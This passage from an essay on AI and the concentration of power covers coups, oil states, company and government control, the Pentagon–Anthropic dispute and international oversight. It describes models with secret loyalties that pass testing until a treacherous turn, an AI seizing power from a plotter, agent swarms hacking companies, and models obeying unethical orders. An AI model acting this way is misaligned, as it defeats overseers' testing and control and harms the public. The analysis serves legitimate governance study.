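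|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | More than 40% |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | More than 50% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | More than 80% |
| 40,000 | 60,000 | Even 100% is not enough |

Soldiers can no longer stop the ruler by refusing to fight once machines make up 60% of the force, so this part of the elite argument holds even if machines don't do everything better than people. Soldiers who changed sides would be harder to overcome than soldiers who stayed in barracks. The machines may also need people to maintain them. If 2,000 technicians could ground the whole fleet, the ruler would still depend on them, but could watch and reward 2,000 people more easily than 100,000.

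### How automation weakens each hold

Officials can resist a ruler more quietly than soldiers can, by losing a file, warning a suspect or applying a harsh rule gently. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers will like AI systems partly because systems they can control don't take bribes, build up power of their own or object on principle. Most citizens would welcome less bribery, but incorruptible border guards would also stop dissidents who could otherwise have bribed their way out of the country.

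Some experimental evidence suggests that machines object less than people do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Delegating also affected the people giving the instructions. Over 80% of them cheated when they could give the machine a goal instead of exact rules, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and cheating in an experiment is very different from firing on a crowd. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a machine will refuse orders that a decent official would refuse.

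People who have no other way to influence a government can still protest, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use surveillance against unrest. That surveillance might also reduce ordinary crime, which would make it popular. They also expect AI to help write and interpret laws, which might become too complex for people to use without AI. A citizen could then have a right to appeal but be unable to tell whether the appeal had been handled properly.

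None of this abolishes elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue only that a government loses less by ignoring people who contribute little in taxes or work. Pensioners are a good counterexample. Most have stopped working and none fight, yet democratic governments treat them rather well because they vote. But their votes matter because officials and soldiers carry out election results even when the ruler has lost.

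### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. Davidson discusses the report in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

The simplest way to rule without consent is to replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey a person instead of the law. This mainly suits people who already hold high office. A president who had lost an election could order an automated army to keep him in the palace, and nobody in the chain of command would have to agree.

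A system could also have a secret loyalty. Somebody at an AI company might train a model to serve their own interests while appearing to serve its users. If the armed forces then adopted the model, that person would have influence over an army they had never commanded. Testers would struggle to detect the loyalty because, as in a treacherous turn, the model would behave well until it mattered. If the model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

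The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's. The group could use it to plan, persuade, break into computers or design weapons. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies run their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. They warn that a company could build up power this way without outsiders noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

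A head start is worth more if the growth rate keeps rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which two groups follow the same growth curve and one is a single period ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, where output at time *t* is *e^t*, the leader always has about 2.7 times the follower's output. But if the growth rate keeps rising, so that output is *e^(t²)*, the leader has about 20 times as much at *t* = 1 and 150 times as much at *t* = 2. The example leaves out spying and copying, which let followers catch up, but it shows why people who expect AI to speed up its own development worry about leads of only a few months.

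Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a democratic government would face these dangers at home if it built the most powerful AI first, even though some people hope that doing so would avoid them. Supporters of a race between the United States and China assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would give its owner a decisive advantage over other countries' armed forces. If so, the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too, which would make a coup much easier. The race would also force them to work quickly and secretly, leaving little room for public oversight.

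Katzke and Futerman's argument is conditional, and they don't claim that superintelligence would actually be so decisive. Being able to beat a foreign army also doesn't guarantee being able to rule at home. American presidents have had nuclear weapons since 1945, but could hardly use them to win a disputed election. AI would be more useful for ruling at home because it can watch, persuade or arrest individuals. Whether the controllers could use it against their fellow citizens would depend on how many people had to approve its orders, and a rushed, secret project would probably keep that number small.

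A successful plotter might not stay in power for long. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to do so, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI's aims differed from the plotter's, it could take power for itself. If he had already removed everyone able to refuse him, no one would be left to help him regain control of his machines.

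### What oil states show

A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, is the closest existing thing to a government that doesn't need its people's work. In theory, the ruler can keep taxes low and use the oil money to buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say and the army has more reason to stay loyal.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil holds back democracy. Oil-rich countries are often autocratic, but some might have been autocratic without it. To address this, Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used data going back to 1800 to examine what happened within each country as its resource income changed. It found no systematic tendency for resources to hold back democracy. Their 2007 draft also found no link between dependence on resources and the survival of authoritarian governments.

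Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry, with takeovers peaking between 1973 and 1976. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it.

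Haber and Menaldo had also argued that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states were better off politically or unaffected, since most had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil had made much more progress. A resource-reliant state could therefore become more democratic and still fall behind countries without oil.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger case. Their result fits the theory, which is about governments that receive the money, and it holds whichever year between 1982 and 1990 they choose as the turning point. But it covers only about three decades, and it shows that oil helps autocracies survive, not that it destroys democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This is fairly encouraging for countries that are already democratic, but Norway isn't a full test,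 because its government still depends on people to do the country's work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Rulers who don't need to tax their people don't always leave them poor. Irwin and colleagues, who proposed the token tax, greatly overstate the problem when they write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income per person of a little over $8,000 a year. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money.

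Eibl and Hertog think autocrats with oil share the wealth widely when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Omanis got clinics partly because they could have revolted. An AI-run state might be even richer than Oman and have nothing to fear from its people, which would give it less reason to share its wealth with them.

The most important flaw in the oil analogy is that oil pays for soldiers but doesn't replace them. Rulers funded by oil still need people to run the ministries and police the streets, so the analogy probably understates how much leverage people would lose under full automation.

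On the other hand, AI may not fill the treasury as oil does. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where governments tax work more heavily than capital. In the model, if public services grow with demand, automating more of the public sector puts extra strain on the budget in all but two member states. If foreign investors own all the new capital, the government can't collect consumption tax on the profits they take home. It can't tax those profits as capital income either if countries tax investors where they live. Governments would then resemble oil-producing countries before the 1970s, when the oil companies kept most of the profits. The owners of AI companies might be able to do without the public, while a poorer government would still need its taxpayers.

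### Ruthless, humane or paternal

If an elite did stop needing everyone else, FC imagined that it would exterminate them, gradually reduce their birth rate until they died out, or look after them like a good shepherd. None of these outcomes follows from the premises. E1 to E3 would make all three possible by removing the elite's need for other people, but they don't establish what the elite would want.

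An elite would need a motive for the ruthless ending, and saving money is a weak one. In the 10,000-unit economy from the last section, an elite could keep everyone at the living standards of the old 200-unit economy for at most 2% of output. Saving money would be a stronger motive if land or energy became very scarce, as Moravec expected. Fear is a more plausible motive, since rulers have often killed people they thought might rebel. But the surveillance and automated forces that would let an elite kill everyone else would also give it less reason to fear a rebellion.

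The humane ending would be slow. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, it would take 13 generations, or roughly 390 years, to get below a million, and the elite's descendants would have to want the same thing throughout. That can't be dismissed completely, because a regime could store its values in AI systems that stayed loyal to them and copied them unchanged, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. A low birth rate alone wouldn't be evidence of such a plan, since South Korean women had fewer than one child each on average in 2023 without any elite intending their extinction.

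The paternal ending is the easiest to believe because it requires only a little goodwill and little sacrifice from the elite. Oman is a partial example. In FC's version, the elite also treats discontent as an illness. That part depends on his theory that people without necessary work can't be content. Without that theory, the main danger is that the elite's goodwill won't last. If each new ruler had a 5% chance of being cruel, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the next 20 was.

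FC also writes as if the elite would act as one. The humane ending depends on this most, because a single faction that let its people have children would make the plan fail. The ruthless ending needs either unity or rivals who wouldn't intervene, while several elites could each be paternal towards their own populations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one reason to expect a single elite, which it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first country or company to automate AI research gets a lead that nobody can close, then turns it into overwhelming military power. Even if that is right about countries, the winning state might not stay stable internally, as the paper notes. Its generals, ministers and engineers could still fight over who controlled the machines.

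### What could hold an elite back?

Rival elites would make a single worldwide plan less likely, but they wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else. In 1215 English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta. Most of its protections covered free men, and much of the population was unfree. Later rivals often offered ordinary people something because they wanted their votes, taxes or military service. Two factions with machine armies would have less reason to make such offers.

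Courts and elections are a better protection while they still work. Arbel and colleagues rely on them when they argue that people would keep the power to elect governments and regulate AI, and Norway shows that strong institutions can survive large government revenues that don't come from taxpayers. But a judge needs guards to enforce a ruling that removes a president. If the guards are machines, the ruling matters only if they obey the court over the president. A legislature could require this by law before it automated the guards, but afterwards it might need the president's permission.

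Spreading capable AI widely would make it harder for a few people to keep exclusive access to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to distribute data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and to keep the best models available to many users. Arbel and colleagues cite an argument by Goldstein and Salib that AI is not a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several. If they are right, concentration is not inevitable. Citizens could use their own AI to spot fraud, organise or prepare a lawsuit. But their AI wouldn't stop an armed drone, and a company could cut off access to a model that ran on its computers. Public access to ordinary models would also help little if companies kept far better ones for themselves. Stix and colleagues propose limiting who can use those internal systems, having a board oversee them and telling selected government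 agencies what the systems can do. These measures would make it harder for a company to plot in secret, but would help less against a plot within the government.

The most direct protection would be machines that refused unlawful orders. Joy quotes Moravec's version of this idea, a proposal for laws decreeing that robot industries be "nice". Katzke and Futerman compare it to wanting soldiers who refuse illegal commands, and say a superintelligence would need principles that overrode its operators' instructions. But a ruler who controlled parliament could make the order lawful, and a hidden loyalty could override the machine's principles. Refusal also gives the machine a little power over the people who are supposed to control it. That is probably worth accepting if the machine can only decline an order and can't act against the person who gave it.

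Soldiers who receive an unlawful order each decide whether to obey it, while 60,000 machines running copies of one program would probably all respond the same way. If the program reliably refused such orders, it could protect people better than soldiers' consciences do, but anyone able to retrain it could remove that protection from the whole force at once.

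## Should companies, governments, an international body or the wider public hold control?

In late 2026, the people able to retrain the most capable machines worked for a handful of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the strongest AI models the public could use, and had stronger ones they had not released. In June, two members of Congress drafted a bill that would place special duties on developers that take in at least $500 million a year and have trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names five companies the bill would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The best models that anyone could download came from China and were some months behind.

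A few companies also control the hardware. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total, which is larger than Norway's public wealth fund, covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

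These companies control different things. A chip maker can refuse to sell, and the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant, but only the developer can retrain the model. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a single AI system can have several controllers at once. Transferring control might therefore mean transferring all of it or only one part, such as the right to stop a release.

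| Holder | Who gives orders | Who can remove them | What they know | What they gain | How they typically fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Chief executives | Boards, or shareholders with enough votes | Most about the machines, and first | Profit and a lead over rivals | They race, and cut checks to keep up |
| Governments | Ministers and officials | Voters, legislatures and sometimes courts | The law and foreign threats, but little about models they didn't build | Security, revenue and power | They act in secret or punish critics |
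| An international body | A council of member states | The member states | What members declare and inspectors find | Protection from each other | Deadlock and evasion |
| The wider public | Each user, or an assembly | Nobody, or the voters | Their own lives and values | Access and a say | Misuse by a few, or the powerful ignore them |

### Companies

Companies know more about their machines than anyone else does, so they are the first to find problems, but they don't find all of them. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it did not meet safety standards in internal tests, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports. But OpenAI had missed a worse problem that summer, when a swarm of 700 of its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that provides AI infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal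 With China* lists this alongside similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies in May during testing.

Somebody has to be able to remove a chief executive who makes bad decisions. Anthropic's answer, announced in 2023, is a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can elect most of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without its members' consent. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

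OpenAI's earlier structure failed its only serious test. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its staff, so its control was nominal. At Meta nobody else has even the legal right to remove the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he holds about 60% of the votes.

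On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company should monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for making sure problems get fixed.

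Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought this better than companies grading only their own. That seems fair, since an outside auditor may notice what a company's own staff have learned to overlook. But none of the four layers lets an outsider stop a release, so a company could still release a system after a bad report.

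Competition makes companies more likely to carry on. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls this a rare meeting of minds. Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They have a reason to do so, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while a rule that binds everyone does each company much less harm. Sharma and Monalisa point out in The Indian Express that each company in such a race can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

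Outsiders who object to a company's decisions can do little except embarrass it. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement may have worried potential buyers of Anthropic's shares, but it could not restore the commitments, which Anthropic had made voluntarily and was free to withdraw.

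### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can bind companies and can be voted out, which are strong reasons to give them the final word. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested that idea in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains most of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably without a person, and that surveillance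 law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The number of analysts available to read lawfully collected records limits how many people an agency can follow, and software removes that limit.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The second threat implied that the Pentagon could not do without Claude, which conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

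Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei was still sending him draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

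The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied it a fair process, and gone beyond what the law allowed. She also rejected the Pentagon's main technical fear, that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time, which its lawyers had raised in court, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic cannot monitor, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the military, so it had no technical way to enforce the two limits in its contract.

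On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The California case involved a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the motive is good. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, whereas Lin had read much the same events as punishment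 for those statements.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced contract terms the government disliked. National Law Review suggests that, on the majority's reading, a software company might qualify for designation merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

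People disagree partly because they are looking at different points in a model's life. The Pentagon can in practice decide what Claude does after delivery, but Anthropic decides beforehand what the next version will refuse. Lin's finding settles the first point, and the appeals court was worried about the second. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch an obvious refusal, but testers could miss one that appeared only in unusual situations.

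The best argument for the Pentagon is about democracy. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military relies on should not keep control over lawful military uses. He has a point, because nobody elected Amodei. If one company could forbid surveillance that the law allows, another could forbid the defence of an ally its owner disliked.

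But a supplier's refusal can also protect people, as a soldier's can. If a government can shut out any supplier that refuses, soon only compliant suppliers will remain. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without penalising Anthropic. That would have left both sides free, but it would not have settled whether the state may use AI to watch its own citizens. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the laws Congress writes.

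### What Congress might let the state block

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The differences between them described below come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the state could block |
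|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of unacceptably dangerous models, growth in capabilities beyond set bounds, and AI development with too little human oversight |

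Much depends on when a government can use its power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. If evaluators thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster within three years, the company's lawyers would argue, perhaps successfully, that the risk was not imminent.

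The MONITOR Act avoids that argument by requiring approval before a release, but a company could still use an unapproved model internally. Only the SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before internal use. It could also require companies to keep people involved in AI research, which would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated research.

The act's weakness is that most of it would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Claude took six months to go from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it. By the time the regulator began work, people might no longer be doing much of the research it was supposed to keep them involved in.

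Regulators also need to measure what they are regulating. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed framework and found no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or self-improvement. It also found no definition of "severe risk", though several of the framework's duties depended on the term. Under the framework, a federal agency would have developed the methods later, together with the companies being measured. Involving the companies is understandable because they have the expertise, but it would give them influence over how strict the tests were.

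The government's existing reviews show what can go wrong without clear rules. Under an executive order, companies can voluntarily submit models for review before release. In August, five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Nolan reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had representatives at a White House meeting about the rules that week. A small company can't easily comply with a standard it hasn't read, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had angered them.

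### An international body

American law can't stop a Chinese company from building a system that American companies are banned from building. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Countries could organize such an effort in at least three ways.

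The most modest form of international control is an inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI version would keep a register of advanced chips, visit large data centres and check that nobody was training a model above an agreed size. Companies would still run the machines, and the inspectors would control only the size limit.

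An international body could more easily enforce a limit on computing because large data centres are hard to hide. Suppose a country wants a secret gigawatt of computing and splits it into 20 sites of 50 megawatts. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each site in a year, the chance that all 20 stay hidden is about 12%. But if better algorithms halve the computing needed each year, after four years the same project would need only about 63 megawatts. That would fit into two small sites, and the chance that both stay hidden for a year is 81%. The body would have to keep lowering its limit, and its members would have to agree each time.

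A second design is a joint laboratory, like the physics centre CERN near Geneva. Member states would pool their chips and build frontier models together, so none could secretly get ahead inside the project. They would still need to prevent secret projects outside it, so a joint laboratory needs inspectors too. It would also put the world's most capable machines in one place, under one director.

The most ambitious design is an international authority that owns the dangerous technology. The United States proposed one for atomic energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. The authority would have controlled all atomic activities that could lead to weapons, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to do so before then. They did not reach an agreement, and the Soviet Union tested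 its own bomb in 1949.

The United States and China face the same difficulty. A limit on frontier training would suit only the leader, because it would preserve whatever gap existed on the day they signed it, while sharing technology to close the gap would suit only the follower. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so China could reasonably see a register of chips as a list of things to take away next. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, endorsed Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" after signing the accord.

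Recent diplomacy has moved away from binding limits. Governments at the first AI summit, in Britain in 2023, focused on safety. MeriTalk reported that the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and that this matched the Trump administration's position.

An international body modeled on the IAEA would have the most trouble enforcing its rules against the United States and China, where enforcement would matter most because they have the leading AI companies. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but either country can veto the Council's response. The new body could more easily restrain countries without a veto, such as Brazil or Belgium.

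In The Korea Times' *AI supremacy*, the venture capitalist Daniel Shin writes that no company, government or bloc should have unchecked authority over AI, and he looks to international checks and balances. But an international body strong enough to overrule both countries would itself be unchecked if it owned the best machines, because no rival could oppose it and nobody could move to a country outside its reach. An inspectorate that can count chips but can't run them avoids this danger. The two countries are unlikely to accept any design, but they are more likely to accept this one than the others.

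### Spreading control widely

Zuckerberg wants to avoid any central control of AI. In a July 2026 article for The Wall Street Journal, he wrote that it "seems dangerous" to claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*, he thinks everyone should have access to superintelligence, and that its main purpose should be to make individuals more capable, not to automate their work. He expects more jobs as a result, because people could start businesses without raising much capital.

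The argument has some force, whoever makes it, because if a few people hold the only capable machines, everyone else has to trust them. But Zuckerberg would keep his majority of Meta's votes, so his plan would spread the use of AI much further than the power to decide what Meta builds.

The Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, defends private owners on different grounds. Worstall argues that if AI creates vast new powers, the greedy should have them rather than the power-hungry. He says greedy people leave others alone once they have luxuries such as Ferraris and yachts, while officials who want to control people for their own good never stop, because their consciences approve. Worstall takes this from C. S. Lewis, who thought it might be better to live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies". He concludes that AI should be fully privatised at once.

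Worstall is right that rulers with good intentions can be oppressive, as FC's good shepherd would be. But his argument fails if the same person wants both money and power. Someone who can already afford yachts may go on to buy a newspaper and influence over politicians. Lewis's robber barons also needed other people to produce the wealth they took. An owner whose machines produced everything would have less reason to protect those people's livelihoods.

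The main objection to wide access is misuse. Suppose one person in 10 million would use a highly capable model to attempt mass murder. Among a billion users, that is 100 people. If safeguards stop 99% of them, one succeeds on average. A company that runs the model on its own computers can improve the safeguards after a near miss or close an account. It can do neither once people have downloaded the model. Amodei has urged caution about open models for this reason. According to Entrepreneur, he considers them harder to control after release.

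Concentrating control in a few companies also carries risk. If each of five companies had a 2% chance of abusing its power disastrously, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. Whether this risk is larger than the risk of open access depends on what the model can do. Open access looks sensible for a model that helps people write contracts but very unwise for one that helps them make a virus, so a single policy for all models would be wrong for one of them.

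Open models also spread power less than they seem to, because running them takes chips. If a model as good as Anthropic's were free and each agent cost $2 an hour to run, matching the 30,000 agents on the company's main internal platform would cost about $526 million a year. A town with $1 million a year could run 57 of the same agents, and it would probably rent the chips from one of the five companies with the $3 trillion in commitments. A cloud company could therefore still cut off people who have the model but no chips of their own, even though the model's developer could not.

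### Letting the public decide together

The public can also hold control collectively, most obviously through elections, without everyone running a machine. In one survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Eastland connects Trump's new interest in safety to the approaching November elections, in which over 70% of voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits. Voters had real influence, but the resulting accord had no legal force.

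Citizens' assemblies allow more careful decisions. Members, chosen by lot, hear from experts and discuss a question over several weekends before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades, and recommended changing the constitution. About 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

France's results were less encouraging. In 2020 an assembly of 150 people made 149 proposals on climate change, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He rejected some and the government weakened others. Members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Unlike the Irish assembly's main proposal, which went to a binding referendum, the French proposals went to politicians, who could choose which to adopt.

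Public input on AI has so far been closer to the French case. In 2023 Anthropic helped to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and trained an experimental model on the answers. When it released Claude 3 the next year, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights. The participants could not make it adopt the rest. California's Engaged California programme gathers residents' views on AI for state agencies to consider, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, but the agencies can still reject them.

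An assembly is poorly suited to deciding within days whether a particular model is safe to release, since the Irish process took about 18 months from the first discussions to the vote. Assemblies are much better suited to questions about aims, such as how much surveillance people will accept in return for less crime, or how much risk of disaster they will accept for a cure for a disease. Engineers have no special authority over these questions.

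### Requiring more than one approval

Since each holder of control has a different weakness, it may be safer to require two of them to agree. Suppose a company wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, and a regulator does so at the same rates. If either can approve a release alone, dangerous models get through more often. If both must approve it and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe models are rejected, including some that would have saved lives.

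The benefit disappears if the company and the regulator make the same mistakes. A regulator that used the company's tests, data and former employees might approve nearly all the dangerous models that the company had approved, leaving the figure close to 20%. So a second approval helps only if the regulator can investigate independently, which favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over auditors who depend on what a company shows them.

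A company, a regulator and a court could each have the power to halt a model temporarily, but none could put it to a new use alone. This would make a coup or a reckless release harder and limit the damage if one of them abused its power. A model that already runs a power grid would need a fallback before anyone could safely halt it.

Someone must also be able to overrule the regulator. An agency that can block dangerous models can also block a model because its maker criticised the president. The company would then need a court that could see the evidence and act before the business failed. Anthropic waited almost six months for its ruling in California. It had billions of dollars and some of the best lawyers in the country, but a company with 20 employees might not have lasted until the hearing.

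## Are there options besides full machine control and full human control?

Companies, regulators and courts can share control, and people can share it with machines. FC's two-way choice (premise A3) leaves out such mixtures, and there are at least four alternatives to it. People could set the aims and leave the rest to machines, or keep certain decisions for themselves by rule. They could merge with the machines, so that it no longer matters which of the two decides. Or they could refuse to build machines that do everything better than people do, so that premise A1 never comes true.

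### People set the aims and machines carry them out

Chin and colleagues argue that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. They give the example of a delivery company, which sets each driver's route and schedule but lets the driver decide when to brake and how to carry the parcels. They also describe a shepherd who moves a flock with the help of a dog but doesn't control each sheep.

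This kind of control depends on a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. The delivery company might look at late deliveries once a week and change the routes or bonuses, while its drivers respond to traffic every second. Similarly, people who set aims for machines would run a slow outer loop around the machines' fast ones, so they wouldn't have to match the machines' speed.

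The loop also needs enough different responses to deal with whatever happens, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. If 12 kinds of trouble can delay a lorry, each needing its own response, and company rules allow only four responses, the other eight kinds will make deliveries late. The company could relax its rules, but then drivers would have more ways to do things it didn't want. Likewise, the more surprises an AI system can handle alone, the more ways it has to fail to achieve the purpose of its instructions.

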